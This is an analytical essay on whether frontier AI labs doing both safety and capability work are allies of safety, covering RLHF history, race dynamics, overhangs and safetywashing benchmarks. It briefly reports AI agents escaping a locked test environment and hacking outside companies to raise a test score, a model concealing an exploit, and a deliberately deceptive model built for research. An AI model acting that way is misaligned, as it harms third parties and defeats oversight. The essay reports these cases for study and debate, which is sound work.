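# Whether an AI lab that does safety work while advancing AI capabilities can be judged an ally of safety

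## What does it mean to call an AI lab an ally of safety?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable available at the time. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the best known, and their competitors include Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. These companies do capability work, which makes AI systems able to do more or to do it more cheaply, and safety work, which aims to reduce the harm AI systems may cause. People who fear advanced AI have disagreed for years about whether a company that does both is on their side. They disagree partly about facts, but they also use "ally" in different senses. One person may be judging a company while another is judging something the company did last month.

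Capability work draws on training data, computation and better algorithms, the three ingredients Anthropic listed in a 2023 statement of its views. In 2019 several of the company's future founders worked out how predictably a model improves as developers make it larger and train it on more data. The same team then led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model (a system that learns to produce text by training on huge amounts of it).

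Safety work includes research, safeguards, testing and support for regulation. In 2023 a Vox reporter watched Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, plan a typical experiment. Hubinger wanted to deliberately build a deceptive version of Claude, the company's model, with a public goal of answering helpfully and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team would then apply the standard training method, which uses human ratings to steer the model's behaviour, and see whether the model was still deceptive. A technique that removed the deception might also work on a model that had become deceptive unintentionally.

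### Why some people fear advanced AI

The central worry is misalignment, meaning that a system's goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended, perhaps in ways that stay hidden until it has more power to act. Anthropic's statement compares the problem to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice cannot spot a grandmaster's. Developers who build a system more competent than themselves are in the novice's position, and if its goals conflict with theirs, they may find out too late.

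Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human work, could make this worse because each generation may arrive faster than people can check the last. In an interview for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), AI researcher David Krueger called it "insane" to hand such a process over to a system that is not clearly aligned. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expects that systems developed this way could quickly invent new weapons and overpower humanity in a conflict. Even without misalignment, people could use an obedient system for cyberattacks or bioterrorism.

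People disagree about how soon any of this might happen. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board, who sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. The magazine treats that timescale as an outlier. Even within the AI safety community, most people think such extreme risks are a few years away, and outsiders dispute many of the premises.

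Some evidence supports the worry. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Nobody was hurt, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that equally misaligned but more capable agents could have done catastrophic damage.

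If the danger is real, the obvious remedy is to go slower, and here the labs run into race dynamics: the pressure on competing developers to move faster and take less care because others may get ahead. Axios describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs can each go fast or slow. Both would be safer if both went slow. But a lab that slows alone loses its lead, and the world is not much safer, because the other lab builds the dangerous system anyway. So each goes fast whatever it expects the other to do, and they end up somewhere neither wanted to be. (This assumes that each lab would rather race than be overtaken. A lab that feared the extra risk more than it feared losing would face no such dilemma and could simply slow down.)

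Many lab employees accept this picture. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter reprinted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

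### How the labs came to do both kinds of work

The three best-known labs all began among people who took these dangers seriously. DeepMind came first, in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. One co-founder, Shane Legg, had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Another, Demis Hassabis, has said it might be best to pause as superintelligence came near and study the systems in minute detail. Scott Alexander, who tells this history on the blog Astral Codex Ten, guesses that DeepMind's founders hoped to gather the talent in one careful lab so that nobody would have to race.

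The prospect of one company in the lead alarmed other people. Musk worried that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", according to emails in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was coming anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). That December they and others announced OpenAI, a nonprofit whose founding statement gave equal weight to how much human-level AI might benefit society and how much it might damage it. OpenAI (2024) later explained that AGI turned out to need far more resources than the founders had imagined. Donors had given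 the nonprofit over $130 million in total. By 2023, Vox reported, OpenAI had raised more than $11 billion, most of it from Microsoft.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to build a company that would put safety first. They held that useful safety research needs frontier models, because large models differ in kind from small ones and theory alone goes wrong. Frontier models are expensive, so the company had to sell products. In a 2023 statement, Anthropic acknowledged that its safety research might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, but argued that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

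Amodei has since described a larger ambition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that Anthropic's founders hoped to make the total risk from AI lower than it would have been without the company. They hoped to create a "race to the top" by showing that responsible practice is possible and letting competition for staff and customers push rivals to copy it. Amodei concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead accelerates the whole field.

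Much of this reasoning takes the form "someone will build it, so better us than them", and Altman's email is the plainest example. But acting on this argument helps make its premise true, because each careful new entrant gives the others one more competitor to worry about. Alexander points out that OpenAI could hardly claim to be avoiding a race, because its creation probably started one with DeepMind.

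### The fossil fuel comparison

Alexander told this history in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022), which opens by imagining that oil companies and environmental activists belong to one "fossil fuel community". Exxon and Shell would be its capabilities wing, Greenpeace and the Sierra Club would be its safety wing, and everyone would go to the same parties. Alexander wrote that AI safety works the same way. Two of the biggest safety teams were inside the two biggest capability companies, and people worried about AI kept founding and investing in such companies.

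Alexander favored keeping what he called "a sort of alliance" between the safety movement and AI companies. He argued that the companies funded safety teams that did good work and gave those teams access to the latest models. The movement also needed to recruit AI researchers, who would not warm to people trying to shut down their field. He thought a shaming campaign would most hurt the companies that responded to shame, giving the lead to companies that cared less about safety. He asked whether people would rather have OpenAI reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044, or China in 2048. He admitted that he had made up the dates and that a thirty-year gap might change the answer.

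A reply, AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, pointed out that part of the environmental movement really does work this way. It sorted environmentalists into three groups. "De-growth" environmentalists reject the goal of abundant energy. "Alternative energy" environmentalists want abundant energy, but from other sources, such as solar or nuclear power. "Clean fossil fuel" environmentalists expect the world to go on burning oil and gas and try to make that less harmful, with sulphur scrubbers and pipelines that leak less. It would not be surprising if a pipeline safety expert went on to found a fracking company. On this account, AI safety researchers are like the third group. They agree with the AI companies that humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that AGI is the best tool for getting there, and they differ mainly over how hard it will be to make AGI safe. AI Impacts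 wanted to see more people like the alternative energy environmentalists, who would want cures for disease and abundance but not accept that AGI is inevitable.

This explains why the two groups mix, but not whether they should. The pipeline expert offers a useful comparison. If the oil will flow regardless, an engineer who prevents spills is plainly an ally in protecting the rivers. If it need not flow, the same engineer may be helping to get the pipeline approved. One reader of a cross-post of *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* thought AI was still closer to the second case, because billions of people would die without today's energy supply, while society did not yet depend on AI in that way. The time for holding back AI may be running short, since Axios estimated that by July 2026 roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to hopes for AI.

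### Four senses of "ally"

An ally may be someone who shares the aim, which is the sense at issue when people ask whether a lab means what it says. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of spreading fear to win regulation that suited the company. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". But people who accept that a lab is sincere can still object to what it does. Albergotti also cites Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety who agrees that Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried but counts this against the company, because a worried company that builds AI anyway makes it look acceptable for anybody to build it.

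Shapira's complaint is about results, which points to another meaning of "ally", someone who makes the aim more likely on balance. Amodei makes this kind of claim when he says Anthropic lowers total risk. Judging it requires estimating what would have happened without the lab, which nobody can observe. Motives don't matter in this sense of the word, so a company run entirely by cynics could be an ally if its products happened to make everyone safer, and sincere concern for safety would not be enough.

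People deciding whether to trust a lab usually want to know whether it will stick to safety when doing so hurts its business. Good deeds that require little sacrifice are weak evidence of this, because a lab that cared only about profit would do them too, so larger sacrifices are stronger evidence. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that the company sometimes does the right thing when it requires sacrifice, sometimes does not, and sometimes acts as it does because circumstances leave it little choice, in ways outsiders cannot see.

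Lastly, two parties can be allies on a single issue, as rival politicians are when they vote for the same bill. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that after Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Altman agreed and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Neither man had endorsed all of Amodei's plan, and the companies kept investing heavily in more capable systems. Such an alliance is useful while it lasts, but the parties may not agree on the next issue.

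Anthropic's conduct over slowing AI development shows that a lab can pass one of these tests and do worse on another. In July 2026 the company endorsed the employees' letter, which put it on the same side as people who want the world to be able to slow AI development. But in February it had revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published rules on the safeguards its models need as they grow more capable, and removed a commitment to pause on its own if those safeguards were not ready. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports the change among the grievances behind the MisAnthropic Statement, a public denunciation of the company that November. Anthropic passes the test of being an ally on the issue of a coordinated slowdown. But it looks less reliable than it did in January if slowing down would hurt the company and nobody else is doing it, because outsiders lost a promise they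 could have held it to.

The lab might still slow down without the promise. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. The objection doesn't show that the delay was fake, and the post's author believes that something did change, but it does show that outsiders have to take much of a voluntary delay on trust.

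### Enemies who do some good

Gabriel Alfour, an essayist who believes AI could cause human extinction, thinks nice people are bad at recognising enemies because they assume an enemy must be wicked. He defines two parties as enemies when their interests conflict and will continue to, neither expects a reconciliation or lasting compromise soon, and both are actively trying to get their way. One should then expect them to work against each other, even if the people on both sides are pleasant.

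Alfour gives the example of Greenpeace as seen by someone who wants to fight climate change with nuclear power and carbon markets. Most of Greenpeace's supporters are decent people, and the organisation has made the public more aware of climate change, which this critic should welcome. But it also campaigns year after year against the critic's preferred solutions, so the critic should count each dollar it raises as a partial loss. When opposition is less complete, there is more room for bargains and even for temporary alliances against something worse. Alfour puts the companies racing to build AGI in the same class as Greenpeace, but recommends that their opponents stay polite and keep to the rules.

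"Enemy" suggests more hostility than this definition contains, and "opponent" would work as well. The Greenpeace example also assumes that the organisation does more harm than good to the cause it shares with its critic, which the critic ought to establish. But the definition is useful because it matters a great deal whether the conflict will last. A frontier lab has a lasting interest in building more capable models. Someone who thinks that nobody should build superintelligence opposes that interest itself, and no amount of good safety research will change that. Someone who expects superintelligence to come, and wants it built carefully, disagrees with the lab about pace and precautions, which a law or a treaty might settle. The same company can be an enemy to the first person and an awkward partner to the second, even if neither has any facts wrong. Mowshowitz makes the related point in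 *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough, and that opinions of Anthropic depend on what people think would be enough.

### Lab, strategy, act and person

People also argue without noticing that they are judging different things. The broadest of these is the lab's existence, which raises two separate questions, whether it should have been founded and whether it should close now. Someone can believe that Anthropic's founding sped up the AI race and still oppose closing the company, because its rivals would carry on and its safety researchers would lose access to its models.

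Whether a lab's strategy is good is a separate question from whether it is good that the lab exists. Amodei notes that the "race to the top", in which a lab's good example pushes its rivals to improve, still works for a company that is not in front, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz argues from this that if Anthropic can improve its rivals from second place, the benefits of setting a good example do not by themselves justify trying to lead. A critic could therefore be glad that Anthropic exists and still think it wrong for it to try to lead.

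Single acts are easier to assess, so people are tempted to infer too much from them. Publishing a good method for detecting deception in AI models is a good act even if the lab should never have opened. A lab that has lowered total risk still does something bad when it breaks a promise. A long enough series of acts is evidence about a lab's reliability, but one act is weak evidence about its strategy and even weaker evidence about whether the world is better for having the lab in it.

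People who work at AI labs do not all think alike. Mowshowitz reproduces a count showing that about 10% of Anthropic's employees signed the July letter, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind, while xAI's staff were conspicuously absent. In September Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reports that two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him and were still employed there. They may have judged the company much as Coxon did but reached a different conclusion about where they could do most good. Christiano, who fears a catastrophe within months, sits on OpenAI's board and was earlier named as one of the first trustees of a body with the power to choose most of Anthropic's directors. Someone could think that neither company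 should exist and still be relieved that he is on OpenAI's board.

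## Can a lab's safety work be told apart from its capability work?

Anyone weighing a lab's good work against its bad has to decide which work is which, and that decision can determine how they judge the lab. From 2017 onwards, safety-minded researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic worked extensively on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method of steering a model with human ratings that Hubinger planned to test on his deceptive Claude. The labs funded a lot of safety work if RLHF counts as safety work, but if it counts as capability work, some of the people most afraid of AI helped turn AI into a mass-market product.

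The same research often advances both safety and capabilities, so a team's name or intentions can't show which kind of work it is doing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) look for work that improves safety disproportionately, relative to everything else it improves. They point out that speed and security are fairly easy to tell apart in ordinary software. In AI, capability and safety are harder to separate, because a more capable system has fewer accidents but lets anyone who misuses it do more damage.

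### How human feedback became a product

A language model first learns to predict text, which makes it fluent but not necessarily helpful. It may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. RLHF corrects this with human judgements. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. If two answers score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that people will prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), so equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of one point means about 73%. The language model then generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

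Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, worked on RLHF there from 2017 and explained why in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it towards the actions they judged best. He expected this to run into problems eventually, because people cannot foresee the consequences of everything a very capable system does, and a system might behave well until it was too late to stop it. But most researchers then thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in how it might fail. Christiano wanted to get the simple version working so that people would move on to harder ones, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

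In OpenAI's best-known result, published in 2022, raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) trained with RLHF, to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Richard Ngo (2026), who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, cites this in his history *What just happened?* as evidence of how much RLHF mattered. He adds that the larger model had already learned to imitate good answers, so RLHF was being compared with a serious alternative. But InstructGPT had trained on the labellers' own preferences and probably fitted them too closely. Ngo later conceded that accounting for this might considerably shrink the hundredfold difference in size.

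Meanwhile another OpenAI team was building WebGPT, which let GPT models browse the internet. The safety argument was that a model able to look things up would be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined because of it. A commenter on Ngo's history, who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, recalls telling everyone involved at the time that the argument was a bad one. A member of the WebGPT team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it kept the question-and-answer format and the human feedback but dropped the unreliable browsing.

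Much the same happened at the other two labs. Geoffrey Irving, who had led work on human feedback for language models at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model and then led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. The paper's title presented Sparrow as alignment research. Hassabis had expected RLHF to fail, but said afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Anthropic's first paper proposed a general language assistant as a laboratory for alignment. Ngo objects that the company was building an assistant so that it would have something to make safe, rather than making an existing one safer.

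Ngo does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, and he doubts that anyone can calculate this reliably. He objects that researchers justified each step by guessing what would have happened without it. Nobody could check the guesses, people who wanted to do prestigious work could skew them in its favor, and hardly anyone in the field would say so in public. In the comments, a reader told him that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, had admired one of the RLHF papers, which measured how hard developers could push a model towards high scores before its answers got worse. Ngo said this moved him a little towards seeing the work as a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

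### What did it cost?

Christiano still defends the work. He argues that researchers learn more about how RLHF fails by building it than by speculating, and that more ambitious methods need the same techniques. He thinks the work sped up AI only slightly, because imitating good answers works nearly as well and because others would have developed RLHF once it mattered to profits. His "wild" guess is that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, though not the top ten, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

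Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano posted this, was baffled to read it two months after ChatGPT came out. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. It also wasn't obvious to him that others would soon have done the same, since the only other lab with a working RLHF system was Anthropic, whose staff were largely the same people. Christiano replied that ChatGPT took off because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with ordinary users and made it much easier to try, at a time when the public had not noticed how good language models had become.

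Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted this, and estimated that the whole ChatGPT release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. He thought this money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending, and he saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

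Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, soon provided a rough test. It gave hostile and erratic replies, and Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as a sign that the next best method produced a chatbot nobody could sell. Others answered that Microsoft had done a poor job, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. The episode favours Habryka's view, but one botched product is weak evidence of what a careful team could have achieved by imitation alone.

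Christiano's argument that others would have developed RLHF anyway is also weaker than it looks. A reader objected that, if so, the safety benefits would have come anyway too, and the work made no difference. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters. It does, but for capabilities as well as safety. If RLHF arrived a year early, safety researchers could start on the next problem a year sooner, but the chatbot industry also got a year's head start. A commenter on Ngo's post called it "accounting fraud" to take credit for the good effects while treating the bad ones as inevitable.

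A lot therefore depends on what safety researchers did with their head start. Christiano concedes that he had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. Researchers could therefore have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked at a smaller scale. He finds this the most compelling argument against the value of his work.

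### The overhang argument

Christiano also argued that faster progress now could mean slower progress later, because it uses up overhangs. An overhang is a stock of unused resources, such as chips, money or easy improvements, that developers could suddenly use to make AI more capable. People who worry about overhangs care less about when dangerous AI arrives than about how long everyone has with systems just short of it, because they expect most of the useful safety research to happen during that time. So Christiano would rather the first transformative systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because developers who are already spending heavily have less room for a sudden jump.

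Suppose the available computing power doubles every year whatever AI companies do, and models become dangerous after five doublings. If companies always use all the available computing power, researchers get a year to work with each generation of models. If companies instead hold back for four years and catch up in the fifth, the dangerous model arrives on the same date, but researchers have only one year to work with all five generations and lose the time that would have been most valuable.

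The example depends on the words "whatever AI companies do". If successful products persuade investors to pay for more chips, slower AI companies mean fewer chips, and holding back does delay the danger. Ngo presents strong evidence that products had this effect. AI investment made up 39% of US real GDP growth in the first nine months of 2025, and five technology companies were spending more on capital projects than the whole world invested in oil and gas. Ngo also recalls that Altman had used the overhang argument himself but then planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would make any overhang larger.

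Ngo also noticed that safety researchers applied the argument to whichever input they were speeding up. People working on algorithms assumed that chips would be the limit, while others helped foreign AI researchers get US visas or considered starting a European AI project. If everyone speeds up a different input, no input is left to limit progress.

In defense of the overhang arguments, one commenter said that even if AI systems come to improve themselves through better software alone, they will do so more slowly with fewer chips, so it is still better for this to happen early. Another answered that self-improvement now looks likely to begin just as spending on chips is growing fastest, which is close to the worst possible time. Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and defends much of what Ngo attacks, agreed with him that the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect.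 The arguments were right that time spent near the danger is worth more than time spent far from it. But they fail because the supply of chips depended on the success of AI products.

### Can benchmarks separate the two?

Ren and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tried to replace this kind of argument with measurement. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks (standard tests of things like mathematics and reading) and used principal component analysis to find the single scale along which the models differed most. That scale accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% would mean the rankings were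 identical. Higher scores on every safety benchmark mean a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on that benchmark.

| Benchmark | What a high score shows | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
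| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks meant to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By this standard, several safety benchmarks were really capability benchmarks, and Ren and colleagues concluded that this was true of around half of those they examined. A lab could improve its scores on such benchmarks by training a bigger model and report the result as progress on safety. This is safetywashing, which means presenting capability work or ordinary business as safety work to gain trust. Ren and colleagues give the example of Google DeepMind, which reported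 scores on part of a bias test that the test's creators had included only for comparison. Scores on that part had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

This method has limits. A model that becomes more truthful as it becomes more capable is still more truthful, and the correlation shows only that the lab deserves no separate credit for the improvement. A safety technique can also be useful despite a high correlation, because researchers can test it on one model with capability held fixed. GPQA presents its questions as practice material for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors, so its correlation with capability describes the questions, not the supervision. Ren and colleagues reply that norms about how to use a benchmark soon erode when there is an easier way to get a high score.

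Later evidence is less clear. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.45 between capability and its misalignment measure among 21 models, but this shrank to −0.16 when the sample grew to 40. Correlations among models from the same developer averaged near zero, while models from different developers could be similarly capable and differ in safety. This suggests that safety does not simply follow from capability and that what a developer does may matter, which offers some support for judging labs separately.

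Another difficulty in testing AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, is that an agent may avoid doing harm only because it is incompetent. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested eight models that operate phones. One measure taken at safety-critical moments had a correlation of 0.906 with general capability, while a conditional safety score had a correlation of only 0.239. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in several tests agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway. There was also preliminary evidence that more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own.

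### Is safety research inside a lab harmful?

Some critics think safety and capability work are so entangled that safety research inside a lab does more harm than good. Remmelt Ellen, an activist who wants to restrict the labs, argues this in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024). Methods for inspecting a model also help engineers turn it into a product. Researchers who look for dangerous abilities may give colleagues ideas for building them. A serious-looking safety team also helps a lab recruit idealists, lobby politicians and reassure customers. These are real drawbacks, but they make the research harmful overall only if its benefits are small. Ellen believes they are, because he thinks no general method of keeping AI systems safe can keep up while labs scale them so quickly. Someone less pessimistic about that could accept his other points and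 still support the research.

A staff member at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that advertises jobs at the labs, replied to Ellen that the organisation disagreed. It had earlier argued that the line between safety and capability research is "extremely fuzzy" and that some capability work might therefore reduce risk. Ellen was astonished by this argument, and he had a point. If nobody can tell the two apart, that is as much a reason to distrust work labelled as safety as to trust work without the label.

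Marks gave a better reply to the similar charge in Ngo's history. He thinks safety progress will inevitably help labs sell AI, because many of the most obvious faults in AI products are alignment faults. Evidence that a piece of safety work sped up AI is therefore not enough to condemn it, since the judgment also depends on how much worse things would be without it. Marks believes today's systems could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, and that it helps that they reason in text people can read. Ngo agrees that much has gone better than expected but attributes most of this to luck.

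Marks compared some safety researchers to engineers who make weapons more accurate in the hope of sparing civilians, knowing that this also helps their army fight. Ngo liked the comparison and thought it fitted Marks's own position.

Another commenter on Ngo's post suggested discounting such work because companies will fix the faults that annoy their customers anyway, so safety researchers who fix them sooner mostly bring the next model forward. Researchers need as much time as they can get for problems that are harder to see and less profitable to solve. One objection is that extra work can still help with a problem that is obvious enough for a company to work on but not alarming enough to make the world wait for a solution. That seems right, but a lab still deserves less credit for a piece of safety work the more profitable it is.

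By that standard, Ngo's *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026) identifies building AI systems to do alignment research as a present-day successor to RLHF. A system that is good at alignment research will probably also be good at capability research, and every lab wants a system that can do that.

### Sorting four kinds of work

One can ask of any piece of work whether it makes the product more useful, whether it lowers risk, and whether other developers can use it. Sharing work can spread protection if it is a safeguard, or speed up every developer if it is a commercial improvement. Marks asks a version of the last question about his own research. He reasons that if he would be glad for every developer to have it, he is probably not doing it just to put Anthropic ahead. He admits that he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his work would reveal company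 secrets or make models more commercially valuable, and colleagues who want to win the race might object to releasing it.

RLHF makes the product more useful and reduces everyday misbehaviour, but its effect on the most serious risks is uncertain, because it rewards whatever looks good to the raters. It cannot be the only cause of the sycophancy result, since Ren and colleagues found nearly the same trend in models that had not been tuned for chat. Other developers copied the method. RLHF counts as both safety and capability work, but it contributes more to capability. A lab that uses it today deserves little credit for safety, because it could hardly sell a chatbot without it.

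Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has so far done less for products than RLHF, and even Ngo praises Anthropic's early work on it. It lowers risk only if someone acts on the findings. In one promising case, raised in the replies to Ngo's post, Anthropic reported that an internal signal associated with concealment was active while its Mythos Preview model wrote a line of code that triggered an exploit. Other developers can use published methods on their own models. Marks warns, though, that many people in the field think it is full of shoddy work and illusory progress, and he regards practical applications as the best way to find out which insights are real. An insight that passes this test may well also help engineers improve the product. For now, interpretability counts mainly as safety work, but that may change as it improves.

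Filters against biological misuse block requests for help making a weapon. They don't make a model more capable, and they hinder some legitimate biologists. The risk they reduce grows with capability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that GPT-5 might count as less safe than the much weaker GPT-2 simply because it can produce a weapon design. The negative figure for jailbreaks suggests that a better model isn't automatically better protected. Other developers can copy a filter, but they may choose not to, and an attacker can use any model that lacks one. Of the four kinds of work, this is the clearest case of safety work. But if a good filter lets a lab release a model it would otherwise have held back, the filter also speeds up the race between labs.

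Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone cause harm, such as by building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. They do little to improve the product, though Ellen worries that the findings give people ideas. They are also easy to share with rivals, governments and independent testers, and Christiano founded an organisation to run them after he left OpenAI. But if the lab would release the model whatever the result, it learns about the danger without reducing it. A test is safety work if a bad result would stop the release or force the lab to add protections.

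## Does a safety-minded lab at the frontier do more good than harm overall?

A lab's net effect on AI risk is the risk in a world with the lab minus the risk in an otherwise similar world without it. A negative number means the lab makes the world safer. Only one of these worlds exists, so any figure for the other is a guess, but the guess is easier to debate when it is split into parts, and there is evidence about some of them.

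The lab may cause dangerous AI to arrive sooner, which would leave less time to prepare. Its rivals may work faster because they have one more competitor. Other developers may use its published research, for safety or for capabilities. Its example and its lobbying may change industry standards and laws. It may also be the first to build the most dangerous systems, in place of a company that would have taken less care.

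### Why 15% against 30% is not the net effect

Defenders of safety-minded labs often begin by arguing that it matters who builds AGI first. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 15% if this lab is first and at 30% if another company is. These estimates would mean that the lab halves the risk only if it were certain to be first and if the risk would also be 30% had the lab never existed. But the 30% estimate is for a race that includes the lab. Without the lab, the risk might be lower because the race would be slower, or higher because the race would be just as fast and nobody would be setting a good example.

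Write *p* for the chance that the lab is first, *A* for the risk if it is, *B* for the risk if another company is, and *N* for the risk if the lab had never existed. Then:

net effect = *p* × *A* + (1 − *p*) × *B* − *N*

Every number in this example is invented. As above, *A* is 15% and *B* is 30%, and the lab has a 20% chance of being first. The total risk with the lab is then 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 30% = 27%. We can estimate *N* by starting from 30%, because without the lab another company is certain to be first, and then undoing the lab's other effects one at a time.

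| If the lab had never existed | Change in risk (invented) |
|---|---|
| Progress is slower, so there is more time to prepare | −3 points |
| Rivals are under less pressure to hurry | −2 points |
| Nobody has the lab's published research | +1 point |
| Standards and laws are weaker | +2 points |
| Risk without the lab, starting from 30% | 28% |

So the lab lowers the risk by one percentage point, from 28% to 27%. Its fifteen-point advantage over its rivals lowers the risk by only three points, because the lab has a one-in-five chance of using that advantage. Its other effects raise the risk by two points.

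Small changes in these assumptions would make the lab a net harm. If the lab's chance of being first is 10%, the risk with the lab is 28.5%. If the lost time adds five points of risk instead of three, *N* falls to 26%. People who know the subject well disagree by more than this. Habryka's and Christiano's guesses at how far ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward differed by weeks, and neither guess covers how much risk a week adds.

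The formula also treats the first company to build AGI as the only one that matters. If others follow within months, their systems bring their own risks, and the careful lab's lead helps only if the lab uses it, for example to influence how people first apply the technology or what rules governments write. The formula also leaves out how its parts affect one another. A lab that is further ahead probably has more influence on standards, but it frightens its rivals more.

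The answer also depends on whether we imagine that the lab never existed or that it closes now. Asking whether Anthropic should have started means imagining the world without everything it has done since 2021, whereas asking whether it should close now means taking that history as given. Closing would not recover any lost time, but governments and rivals' employees might take the danger more seriously if a very successful company gave up its business for fear of causing human extinction. Anthropic could not have had that effect by never existing.

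### Imagining the industry without Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was about to join Anthropic to work on Claude's character when he wrote *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. In it, he pictured the current AI industry with and without the company, and felt worse about the version without it. He thought Anthropic did more good than harm on average across the ways things might turn out, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked.

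Carlsmith argues that a frontier company can do some useful things that are hard to do elsewhere, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. It can study alignment in the most capable models and publish the results, show the public alarming model behavior, argue for regulation or a pause, and at the right moment set large numbers of AI systems to work on alignment. He thinks these benefits outweigh the harm Anthropic does by adding to the race. But he is wary of counting on the company to do any of this if it would cripple the business. That is a large reservation, because a company's support for a pause would be most valuable when it was in the lead, which is also when giving that support would cost it the most.

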